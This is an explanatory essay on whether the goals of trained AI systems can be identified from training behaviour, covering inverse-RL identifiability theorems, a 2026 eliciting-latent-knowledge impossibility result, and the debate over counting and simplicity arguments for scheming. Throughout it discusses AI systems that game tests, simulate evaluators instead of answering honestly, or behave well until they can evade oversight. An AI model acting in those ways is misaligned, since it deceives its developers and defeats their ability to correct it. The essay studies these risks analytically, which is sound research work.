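# How much practical weight the non-identifiability of an AI system's goals deserves

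## What the data leave open, and what the two sides claim

Developers build modern AI systems by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, until its outputs score well on a body of training data. They do not write the system's goals into its code. More than one goal always fits the system's good behaviour in training, and these goals can call for different actions in a situation that the data did not cover. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when several of its values fit the data equally well, and AI safety researchers apply the term to the goals of trained systems. A situation in which goals that fit the training data call for different actions is an open case.

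Almost everyone agrees that the data leave some cases open, but the two sides disagree about how much those cases matter. Optimists hold that large models extend human concepts roughly the way people intend, so that a system does what its developers meant even in situations no example covered (intended generalization). Pessimists answer that developers cannot put the highest-stakes situations into the training data, such as one in which a system could switch off its own oversight, and that good behaviour elsewhere is weak evidence of how the system would act in them.

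### How a model acquires its behaviour

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model processes a large share of the text on the internet and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next word. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts each parameter to make the actual next word more probable. Over trillions of words, this gives the model its general knowledge and capabilities, as the data-science company Posit explains in *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026).

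A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question or refusing a dangerous request. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces its own answers or carries out a task, a scorer assigns a reward, and the algorithm makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model that predicts people's ratings, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests.

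Some developers also write down what they are aiming for. Anthropic published a description of the values it wants its Claude models to have as *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. The document therefore affects the parameters through examples and scores, like everything else in training, and no step installs a goal directly. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the document.

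Consider a coding assistant that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. Its developers want it to write programs that do what the user asked. "Make the tests pass" is a different goal, but wherever the tests are sound and the assistant cannot tamper with them, both goals require the same code. Call the goals A and B. If A and B lead to identical conduct throughout training, that conduct is equally probable under either, and Bayes' rule gives

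P(A | conduct) / P(B | conduct) = P(A) / P(B) × 1.

Another million well-written programs of the same sort would not change the ratio. Two things can change it. We can learn about the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions that fit the data rather than others, which P(A) and P(B) represent here. We can also observe what the assistant does in a case the data leave open, such as when a test contains a mistake and only a wrong program will pass.

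### A rule with 24 gaps

A small example shows how much can depend on a learner's inductive bias. Suppose an input consists of ten yes/no answers, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and a rule gives a yes or no verdict on each. The developers label 1,000 inputs using the rule they intend. The other 24 verdicts could each go either way, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 rules fit every label, and only one of them is the intended rule. A learner that picked one of these rules at random would get 12 of the 24 verdicts right on average, and its chance of getting at least 20 right would be below 0.1%.

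Real learners do not choose at random among the rules that fit their data. Suppose a learner tries the simplest rules first, those that copy or reverse a single answer, and the intended rule is "copy the first answer". Any two of these simple rules disagree on at least 512 of the 1,024 inputs. Only 24 inputs lack a label, so each wrong simple rule contradicts at least 488 labels. The learner is left with the intended rule and gets all 24 unlabelled inputs right, even though 16.8 million rules fit the labels.

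The learner could stay the same while the developers' intended rule changes to "copy the first answer, unless the last five answers are all yes, in which case the verdict is no". The exception changes the verdict on 16 inputs. If all 16 are among the 24 without labels, the learner receives the same thousand labels as before, again settles on "copy the first answer", and gets 16 of the 24 wrong.

Both versions have the same number of fitting rules, so that number cannot decide the outcome, and the counting arguments that some pessimists make need a further premise about how learners choose. The second version also gives optimists reason for caution, because the learner fails when the gaps coincide with the exceptions. If the developers had drawn the 24 gaps at random, the gaps would have contained fewer than one of the 16 exceptions on average, and the labels would have shown that the simple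 rule was wrong. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether something similar holds for AI systems, with the missing situations being exactly those where the intended goal and its rivals diverge. Formal impossibility results generalize the first half of the example, under assumptions of their own.

### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes "unidentifiability" as the common problem that a dataset does not "contain enough information to adequately pinpoint a specific concept". People on both sides have since used this definition. The paper is about mesa-optimizers, trained networks that themselves search through possible actions for those that score well on an objective represented inside them. In one of its examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door in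 a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so the training data leave open which goal the agent would pursue in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors.

Hubinger and colleagues concluded that most mesa-optimizers with good training scores would have the wrong objective, since many wrong objectives fit the training data as well as the right one. Taken alone, this reasoning runs into the difficulty of the 24 gaps, because the number of candidates does not show how likely each one is. They also gave other reasons to expect proxy goals, which are unintended goals that matched the intended one during training. For example, some proxies will be simpler than the intended goal.

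Their second example makes a subtler point, and it matters more for the argument about language models. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press as often as they can. Yet the record of training does contain the answer, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. The information is there and training makes no use of it. In symbols, with θ for the parameters and π for the policy, meaning the way the agent acts:

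θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the developers' objective, O_base. The agent's own objective, O_mesa, affects that choice only through the policy it produces, so two objectives that produce the same policy get the same score. Richer data about the intended goal will distinguish them only if it includes situations where they lead to different actions.

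### The exchange of 2023

In February 2023 David Wheaton published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The foundation Open Philanthropy later gave it a second prize in a contest for essays on AI risk. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and behaves well for as long as it must so that it can pursue that goal once oversight weakens. Wheaton put the chance of this below one percent for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as an industrial revolution. Wheaton's main reason was that a pretrained model already represents ideas such as following directions and respecting ethical limits before reinforcement learning gives it any goals, so training only has to attach its conduct to an existing concept.

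Jay Bailey, a software engineer who later spent eighteen months at the UK's AI Security Institute, objected in the comments (collected in *All of Jay Bailey's Comments + Replies*), asking why a large dataset should prevent unidentifiability. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had learned from about eight million web pages. Yet when researchers searched for the inputs that most strongly determined its next word, they found strange strings with no evident relation to that word. Bailey took this as an example of what happens when anyone pushes a learned concept to its extreme.

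Wheaton replied that the internet "contains enough information to adequately pin-point following directions". In Wheaton's view, a sophisticated model that had learned from nearly all of it, and was then told to follow directions within ethical limits, might occasionally misread an instruction, but it would be very odd for the model not to understand what it was meant to do. Wheaton regarded the strange strings as a failure of capability under artificial inputs, with no bearing on what a model is trying to do. Bailey answered that what such a system considered "maximally ethical" would by default be about as strange as the strings, but granted that this was a side point because it had little to do with deceptive alignment.

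Wheaton had the stronger argument about GPT-2. That model was weak even by the standards of 2023, and the researchers had used their own procedure to search for extreme inputs, while GPT-2 itself was not searching for anything. Bailey's worry applies to a system that itself looks for the action scoring highest on its concept of the ethical, because such a search tends to end up far from any example. Neither of them argued whether future systems will work that way. The lamp and the button also weaken Wheaton's reply. Internet text does specify "following directions" perfectly well, but it specifies "saying what a grader will like" perfectly well too, and a pretrained model has both concepts ready for use.

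### Three claims under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the model has the human concept, that it acts on the concept, and that it does so in open cases. If the coding assistant correctly answers whether deleting a failing test counts as repairing the program, that is evidence that it has the concept. If its programs do what users asked for on ordinary jobs, its conduct fits the concept, but it also fits the goal "make the tests pass". There is evidence about an open case only when the assistant could delete the failing test unnoticed and leaves it alone.

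Wheaton's reply to Bailey was about whether models have the concept, and the optimists have largely won that argument, since today's models explain human norms fluently, including some they sometimes break. The argument about timing is meant to show that models will also act on the concept. It is a claim about inductive bias, which is the right kind of claim to change P(A) and P(B), but it needs a reason why training would tie the model's conduct to the developers' meaning sooner than to the graders' approval. Anthropic relies on a related expectation when it writes in the constitution that Claude's reasoning will draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text goes into its training. That is plausible, but it leaves open which human concept governs a case where two of them conflict.

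Pessimists can make the opposite mistake of concluding that the model will get an open case wrong because the data do not settle it. On LessWrong, another discussion forum, Bailey wrote that two common claims looked "a bit...contradictory". The first is that many goals correlate with good training performance closely enough for a system to end up with any of them. The second is that a wide range of goals would lead a system to seek power and resources. The claims seem to conflict because the second predicts what a goal will lead to when the first implies that nobody can tell what the goal will be. They can be reconciled, since a prediction about what most goals have in common does not require knowing which one the system has. But this works only if the system pursues some goal persistently over long periods, and non-identifiability gives no reason to think it does.

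### Practical weight

How much all this should count in a decision about building or using a system depends on quantities that the bare fact of non-identifiability leaves blank. The practical weight of non-identifiability is a sum over open cases c:

W = Σ f(c) × p(c) × h(c),

where f(c) is how often the case comes up, p(c) is the chance that the system makes the unintended choice in it, and h(c) is the harm if it does.

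Some invented figures illustrate the sum. Suppose an assistant receives an ambiguous request to tidy up a document a million times a year, misreads it once in a hundred times, and each mistake costs five dollars. These mistakes contribute $50,000 a year. Suppose also that a system in charge of payments gets an opportunity to evade its supervisors once in ten years, and that a wrong choice would cost ten billion dollars. If the chance of a wrong choice is again one in a hundred, this case contributes $10 million a year and far outweighs the first. If the chance is one in a million, it contributes $1,000 and hardly matters. Ordinary use gives a good estimate of p for the document requests but almost none for the payments system, because its opportunities to evade supervision are too rare for anyone to count failures.

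Optimists believe that p is small nearly everywhere, because whatever makes a model handle the ordinary open cases correctly will carry over to the rare ones. Pessimists believe that p is unknown, and perhaps large, in exactly the cases where h is greatest.

The values of p are also not independent. Thousands of copies of a model may be running at once with the same parameters, so if training produced a proxy goal, the same goal will be at work in many open cases on the same day. This leaves the expected sum unchanged as long as harms simply add up, but it makes a long run of good years less reassuring than it would be if the choices were independent. Where failures make each other worse, as when the copies meant to catch an error share the goal that caused it, h has to be larger.

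## What the theorems prove and what they assume

The example of the 24 gaps concerned a rule with yes-or-no verdicts. Researchers have proved related results about goals. The oldest come from the problem of working out an agent's goal from its behavior, which is the reverse of training.

### Many rewards behind one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the agent acts optimally and looked for its reward function, a rule that gives a number to everything that can happen. They found that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, because it makes all policies equally good. To choose among the candidates, they suggested heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. The researchers chose this inductive bias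 themselves, and the observations do not show that it is right.

Ng and Russell had in mind a machine that learns a skill by watching an expert, or a scientist who wants to know what a natural system optimizes. The same mathematics applies when developers watch a trained AI system and try to infer its goal.

Some of the ambiguity does no harm. If someone doubles every reward, for instance, the best policy stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a true reward R would produce under unlimited observation, and let g(R) be whatever somebody wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for every pair of reward functions,

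f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Many common kinds of data pass this test when the aim is to find an optimal policy and the environment stays the same, but they can fail it if the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot must set off for a bridge before it can see whether the bridge is open, and the bridge is open half the time. One reward function gives 10 points for the trip either way. Another gives 1,010 points if the bridge is open and −990 if it is closed. Both average 10 points, so the same routes are optimal under both, and watching an optimal robot for longer would not show which one it has. If the bridge is later open only 40 percent of the time, the average is still 10 under the first but falls to −190 under the second.

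Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of reshuffling can give an action any expected reward wherever the environment's workings have changed. A reward function learned in the old environment is therefore not guaranteed to be right in the new one, and which actions it rewards most there depends on the learner's inductive bias. The result assumes that rewards depend on how an action turns out. If they depend only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

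Observing an agent in a second environment can reduce the ambiguity, as watching the robot after the bridge became less reliable would have done. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. They showed that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine such an agent's reward up to a constant. Developers can do something similar by giving the coding assistant a job where one of the tests contains a mistake. But they can only use environments they can create, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that eliminating the ambiguity is unrealistic except possibly in very narrow domains.

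### Agents that make mistakes

These results assume that the agent is rational, or that its errors follow a known pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, the procedure, including any biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), and for any reward function, some planner turns it into π.

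Four different descriptions fit the behavior of a man who resolves every evening to give up smoking and smokes every morning. He may want to stop but lack the willpower. He may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what he does, including making the resolutions. He may have no wishes and simply follow a fixed routine. He may even want the opposite of everything he does and be perfectly bad at getting it.

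Preferring the simplest description does not solve the problem if simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measured it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives π for any pair that fits, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Once π is given, the three odd descriptions of the smoker take only a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. Simplicity also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. If (p, R) fits, then the pair with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also fits, and its program is barely longer.

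The claim that the sensible description is more complex than the odd ones is a conjecture, not a theorem. It rests on an informal argument that an accurate account of human biases would need a lot of detail. The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could give the sensible description the shortest code of all.

The result has less bearing on the behaviour of trained systems than its title might suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, so every pair gives the same predictions about what the person will do, and no case is open in the sense used so far. The ambiguity becomes a problem when a second agent pursues the inferred reward by its own means. For example, an assistant that concluded the smoker wanted cigarettes would buy him more.

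The theorem therefore bears mainly on plans to teach AI systems human values by showing them human conduct. Such plans need premises about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. Because people often agree about one another's mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some of these premises. A language model has also learned from an enormous number of such judgements in its training text, which gives some grounds for optimism. But someone still has to decide that those judgements should settle what the smoker wants, and that decision is itself a normative assumption.

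### Correct code, and code the engineer would pass

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues returned to the problem as it arises in training. They asked how developers could train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts the developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had posed this question informally in 2021. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable.

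One example from Friedl and colleagues concerns the step from easy cases to hard ones. An agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from labels supplied by a human engineer, and the training code is easy enough that the engineer never makes a mistake. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" therefore require the same label on every training example. They require different labels when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. An agent with the second goal would call that code correct even if it knew about the flaw. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answer its evaluator would mark correct, whether or not it believes that answer.

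In Lemma 1, the general result, S is the set of distributions from which the developers can draw training cases, U is the objective they train on, and Ũ is a rival objective.

- The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two objectives have the same optimal policies on every distribution in S. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if, on at least one possible distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U.
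- An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it acts optimally on each of them.

The lemma concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that competently pursues Ũ out of distribution (in situations unlike those the training data came from). This failure is called goal misgeneralization.

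The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ with perfect skill everywhere. On the training distributions this agent acts optimally for Ũ and, because of the ambiguity, also for U, so the strategy may output it. Since Ũ diverges from U, there is a distribution outside S on which the agent performs very badly according to U.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. U now gives one point for the answer that the evidence makes most probable, and Ũ gives one point for matching the evaluator's verdict. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on S but makes some on a distribution outside it. If the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Better labels on S would not help, because those labels are already perfect. Training on harder code with reliable labels would help with code of that difficulty, but the theorem still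 applies if the evaluator makes mistakes anywhere beyond it.

### What "may" means

The "may" in Lemma 1's conclusion comes from its premise. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents when, "for all the developers know", the training algorithm may output either. So the premise is partly about what the developers don't know, and it assigns no probability to either agent.

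Suppose the developers repeated the training a thousand times from different random starting points, then tested each agent on code whose hidden flaws had since come to light. They might find one evaluation simulator and 999 honest agents, or the reverse. Theorem 5.2 holds in both cases, because the next run could still produce either kind of agent. The theorem therefore leaves p, in the sum for practical weight, anywhere from tiny to nearly one. It also gives no value for the frequency f or the harm h, and it requires the rival goal to do "very" badly by the intended one without quantifying "very".

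The paper's abstract claims more than the theorem supports. It says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, but it omits the condition of indifference. A method can receive feedback on outputs alone and still be far from indifferent. In the example of the 24 gaps, the learner saw only labels, but its preference for simple rules always led it to the same rule. If developers knew that their method had a comparable preference for honesty, Theorem 5.2 would not apply to it. The theorem would also not apply if the method had a preference for simulating the evaluator, but the result would be worse. Which of the two real training favours is an empirical question.

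The theorem also doesn't cover feedback on a model's internals, because its formal setting lets the training objective depend only on what developers observe, which excludes the system's beliefs. If developers could read those beliefs reliably, they would gain little on easy code, where an evaluation simulator's answers agree with its beliefs. On hard code, they could detect the simulator by checking whether its answers matched its beliefs, without knowing whether the code was correct. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read a network's internal workings, as a direction for future work. But a tool that reads beliefs can make mistakes, and a system that learns to predict those mistakes can exploit them.

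### When evaluators make predictable mistakes

Theorem 5.1 reaches a much stronger conclusion about mistakes of that kind. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable when, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. For a yes-or-no question whose answer the agent knows, this means the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on some kind of case the agent can recognize.

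An example with invented numbers shows why this changes the outcome. Suppose ten of 1,000 pieces of code contain a timing fault, and the engineer passes eight of the ten as correct but labels everything else properly. An honest agent that spots all ten faults agrees with the engineer on 992 pieces. An agent that labels all ten faulty pieces "correct" agrees on 998, so training rewards it more. Now suppose the engineer instead makes eight mistakes at random, through tiredness. The honest agent still agrees on 992, but no other agent can expect to do better, because the mistakes can't be predicted from the code. The engineer's error rate is 0.8 percent in both cases, but honesty earns the highest expected reward only in the second.

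The conclusion here is definite, and the theorem does not assume indifference. An inductive bias towards honesty cannot make an agent that is optimal under the training objective honest, because the honest agent is no longer optimal. The bias could still matter in practice, since real training stops short of the optimum. In the example, the dishonest agent's advantage is six points in a thousand, which might be too small to affect a training run. This protection should weaken as systems get better at predicting their evaluators.

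Theorem 5.1 is also limited, because its precise version covers only conduct on the training distributions. An agent that says whatever the engineer would say and an agent that is honest about everything except timing faults both score 998, yet they would behave very differently on new kinds of code. The theorem therefore shows that the agent is dishonest somewhere in training, but not how far the dishonesty extends.

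Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt to show that the agent is dishonest rather than mistaken. The theorem establishes that a robustly capable agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. It holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects its score only directly, so it doesn't cover cases where an engineer reads the agent's explanation before deciding on a label. That exclusion offers little reassurance, because an agent that can persuade its evaluator has one more way to score well without being right.

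Theorem 5.1 is more useful to developers than Theorem 5.2 because they can look for its condition. A more careful reviewer can recheck a sample of the labels to see whether the mistakes cluster in cases that a model could recognize. If so, developers have a reason to expect dishonest answers in those cases, which Theorem 5.2 does not give them.

### What behaviour can still rule out

Developers may not need to know a system's exact goal if they can rule out certain actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out when an observer can rule out an action. They assumed that the agent picks whatever its model of the world predicts will work best, and that this model is accurate about the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

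The running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the training data, 40 percent of patients have one particular level of blood pressure. All of them do well on A, and half of them do well on B. The developers want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. The data do not show how the other 60 percent would respond at that level, so the system's model could predict anything for them. The success rate it expects could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 for A and from 0.2 to 0.8 for B. Because these ranges overlap, an observer who knows the system's goal but not its beliefs cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

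The result changes if that blood pressure was common in training. Suppose 90 percent of patients had it, again with all of them doing well on A and half on B. The range for A is then 0.9 to 1.0 and the range for B is 0.45 to 0.55, so the observer can be sure that the system will not choose B. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable when an observer can rule out at least one of its options. Training in more environments narrows the ranges further.

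They also allowed for a proxy goal, where the medical AI might pursue its own notion of health, which usually agrees with the marker the doctors measure. Without any assumption about how the two are related, behaviour in training rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues assumed that when the marker indicates health, the system's notion does too at least 90 percent of the time. This gives an informative bound on how strongly the system could prefer one treatment to the other, but the bound can never be tight enough to exclude a treatment, because the system might also count many sick patients as healthy.

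A second assumption, that the system counts at most 10 percent of sick patients as healthy, closes that gap. In the version where 90 percent of patients had the relevant blood pressure, the system must then expect at least 0.81 from A and at most 0.595 from B, so the observer can still rule out B. This supports the optimists in principle, because the observer can predict the system's choice without identifying its goal when every goal that meets the two assumptions leads to the same treatment.

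The same calculation is far less reassuring about rare situations. If only one patient in a thousand had the relevant blood pressure, the ranges for both treatments would run from almost zero to almost one. Bellot and colleagues also proved that, whatever the training data contain, an observer cannot rule out any action if the system learns only that something about its environment has changed, without learning how. An opportunity to escape oversight is likely to be rare in training and to differ from it in ways that nobody has specified.

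These bounds allow for every model of the world that fits the data, however contrived. Real training produces some of these models more often than others, so a developer who knew which ones were more likely could predict more than the bounds permit.

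## Which of the fitting goals training tends to produce

Friedl and colleagues proved that training may produce an evaluation simulator. How often it would do so depends on inductive bias, which their theorem doesn't specify. To fill this gap, pessimists argue mostly from how many unintended goals there are and how simple some of them would be, while optimists argue from what a model has learned before anyone rewards it.

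### Counting goals

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states the pessimists' basic argument in general form. A superintelligent system's goal will come from a vast space of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training will produce one of those compatible goals, we should expect that it won't.

In this simple form, the argument would also imply that nobody can build a car, because very few of the possible arrangements of car parts make a car. Training doesn't pick goals at random, just as car makers don't arrange parts at random. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses this comparison to show what the argument lacks, then offers a version that counts only the models that do well in training. That version concerns schemers, Carlsmith's word for models that perform well in training as part of a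 plan to gain power later.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. The model will earn full reward if it wants the coins, something nearly always found alongside them, or the reward itself. These goals all have to stay close to what the developers reward, but a schemer's goal does not. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible may also collect coins diligently if it understands that it is in training and expects good results to bring it power, and so may a model that wants staples or happiness. If scheming is a sensible strategy at all, far more goals lead to full reward through scheming than without it.

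Carlsmith distinguishes two conclusions one might draw from this. The "strict" counting argument treats every high-scoring model as equally likely and concludes that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith does not rely on it, because schemers differ from other models in ways that may affect which model training finds. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't predict well where Bob eats without knowing which food he prefers. The "hazy" argument says only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a good reason to dismiss it. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal, but also the one that persuades. It accounts for a fair part of Carlsmith's estimate of about a 25 percent chance of scheming when developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed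 model that is somewhat better than human level and knows it is in training.

Even if scheming goals greatly outnumber other goals, the imbalance may matter less than it seems. Carlsmith points out that if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps would cancel the imbalance. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps. The ratio is hypothetical, and a step can remove schemers only if they score worse than other models or the training method disfavours them in some other way. If a schemer does exactly what an honest model would do, the reward can't separate the two, just as it could not separate the agent that wanted light from the agent that wanted button presses. Carlsmith hopes schemers would score slightly worse, because they must spend some effort working out when to cooperate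 and looking for chances to defect.

### When simpler goals count for more

A related argument is that simple goals are more likely, since training seems to favour simple solutions. "Follow instructions helpfully and honestly" is a complicated goal, while a schemer's goal can be almost anything, including something very simple. If training settles on the simplest goal that earns full reward, that goal may well belong to a schemer.

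Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but thinks the advantage is tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 percent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would save less than that, because it still needs the concept of honesty to pass for honest. It could save only on what Hubinger calls the pointer, the part that determines which concept the model pursues. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, the pointer would need only 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is a twenty-billionth of the model.

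Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation that Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work, and on that account 50 parameters are worth almost nothing. Other versions of the argument assume that every extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal g:

P(g) ∝ 2^(−K(g)),

where K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest description of g. On this assumption, a goal that takes 50 bits more than its rival is about a million billion times less likely. The estimate of 50 bits therefore supports Carlsmith's conclusion only together with Carlsmith's account of the bias.

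The simplicity argument also has a strange implication. If simplicity outweighed every other factor, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because hydrogen is an easy concept to specify. Carlsmith doubts this and expects a model's goals to have some connection with what was prominent during training. The goal that developers specified and the reward are both prominent during training, so any bias towards prominent concepts would favor the intended goal along with its closest rivals.

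### Networks that generalize anyway

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies to Carlsmith with a parody. It applies the same reasoning to whether neural networks can handle examples they have not seen, a question whose answer is already known.

In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. Networks trained on this task generalize to problems outside the training set. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has about 430 million digits. Almost none of those functions gets even half of the other problems right. From this count alone, we would wrongly expect a network to memorize its examples and fail on everything else.

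Networks can fail in the way the count suggests. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 percent. It avoided the bad networks even though their parameters were close to those of the good one.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50 percent chance. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

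Belrose and Pope's parody defeats the strict argument, which Carlsmith had not relied on. They say it also defeats the hazy argument, because hazy reasoning would have given substantial weight to memorization. That was a reasonable view before anyone had seen large networks work, and a 2006 textbook they cite used curve fitting to illustrate the danger of memorization. Researchers stopped worrying about memorization because they had evidence about it. To stop worrying about scheming, they would need evidence that the bias which prevents memorization also works against schemers.

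In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts parameters, and many settings of the parameters can produce the same function. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Suppose a function is written as a string of 30 bits. If a simple function depends on only the first 20, the other ten can take any values, so 1,024 strings produce it, while only one string produces a function that depends on all 30. Counting strings therefore favours simple functions and predicts that networks will generalize. One commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" for this reason.

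The correction answers the parody of the counting argument, but pessimists now have the harder task of showing that unintended goals correspond to more parameter settings than intended ones do. Researchers do not understand real networks well enough to do that count. Another commenter asked what counting adds once goals are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. This is a fair objection to the slogan that most goals are wrong. It has less force in an open case, because the training data there do not favor one candidate goal over another, whereas the coin tosses favor values near 0.6.

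The analogy with memorization is also imperfect. A network that has memorized its addition examples does badly on new problems, whereas a model with a proxy goal can remain excellent at every new task because it uses its abilities to pursue a different goal. Success on unseen problems shows that the ability carried over, but it is little evidence about the goal when the proxy and the intended goal lead to the same answers.

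Belrose and Pope also reply that a model has no hidden goal over and above its behaviour. They compare the question with an old puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, and flies are usually the small black dots in its surroundings, so nothing in its evolution determines whether it aims at flies or at black dots. Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact to find. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AI systems. This removes the puzzle about how to describe the frog, but whether it would snap at a black pellet is still a factual question that can be tested. Similarly, whatever we call a model's goal, its developers need to know what it would do in an unlikely situation where an error would be disastrous. Belrose and Pope themselves list it as an open question which learned patterns of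 behaviour prevail in unfamiliar situations.

They also give direct reasons to think that real networks are biased against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, and a schemer has to change its conduct drastically on a subtle sign that it could escape. They add that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. That second reason is weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they act. The first is the right kind of evidence, but developers also train models to change their behavior abruptly in some cases, such as when a single altered word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

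### Grue

Neither side can do without an inductive bias, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Under the first rule, emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green, but under the second they will be blue.

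Goodman argued that "grue" needs a date in its definition, and so looks artificial, only because of the language we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise, would need a date to define "green". Simplicity therefore cannot favor "green" over "grue" until we have chosen a vocabulary. Simplicity arguments about AI have the same problem, because, as Carlsmith notes, the length of a program depends on the programming language.

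Goodman proposed that people are right to generalize using words that they have successfully used to generalize before. He called these words entrenched. A pretrained language model has something similar, because it has processed an enormous amount of text in which people apply "green", "honest" and "helpful" to new cases in the ordinary way. A footnote to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), a post that otherwise argues for pessimism, describes a "Grue tax" on rules that change at an arbitrary point. The rule "be helpful until episode 40,000, then do something else" fits the first 40,000 episodes, but a model would have to learn the exception in addition to everything it already represents.

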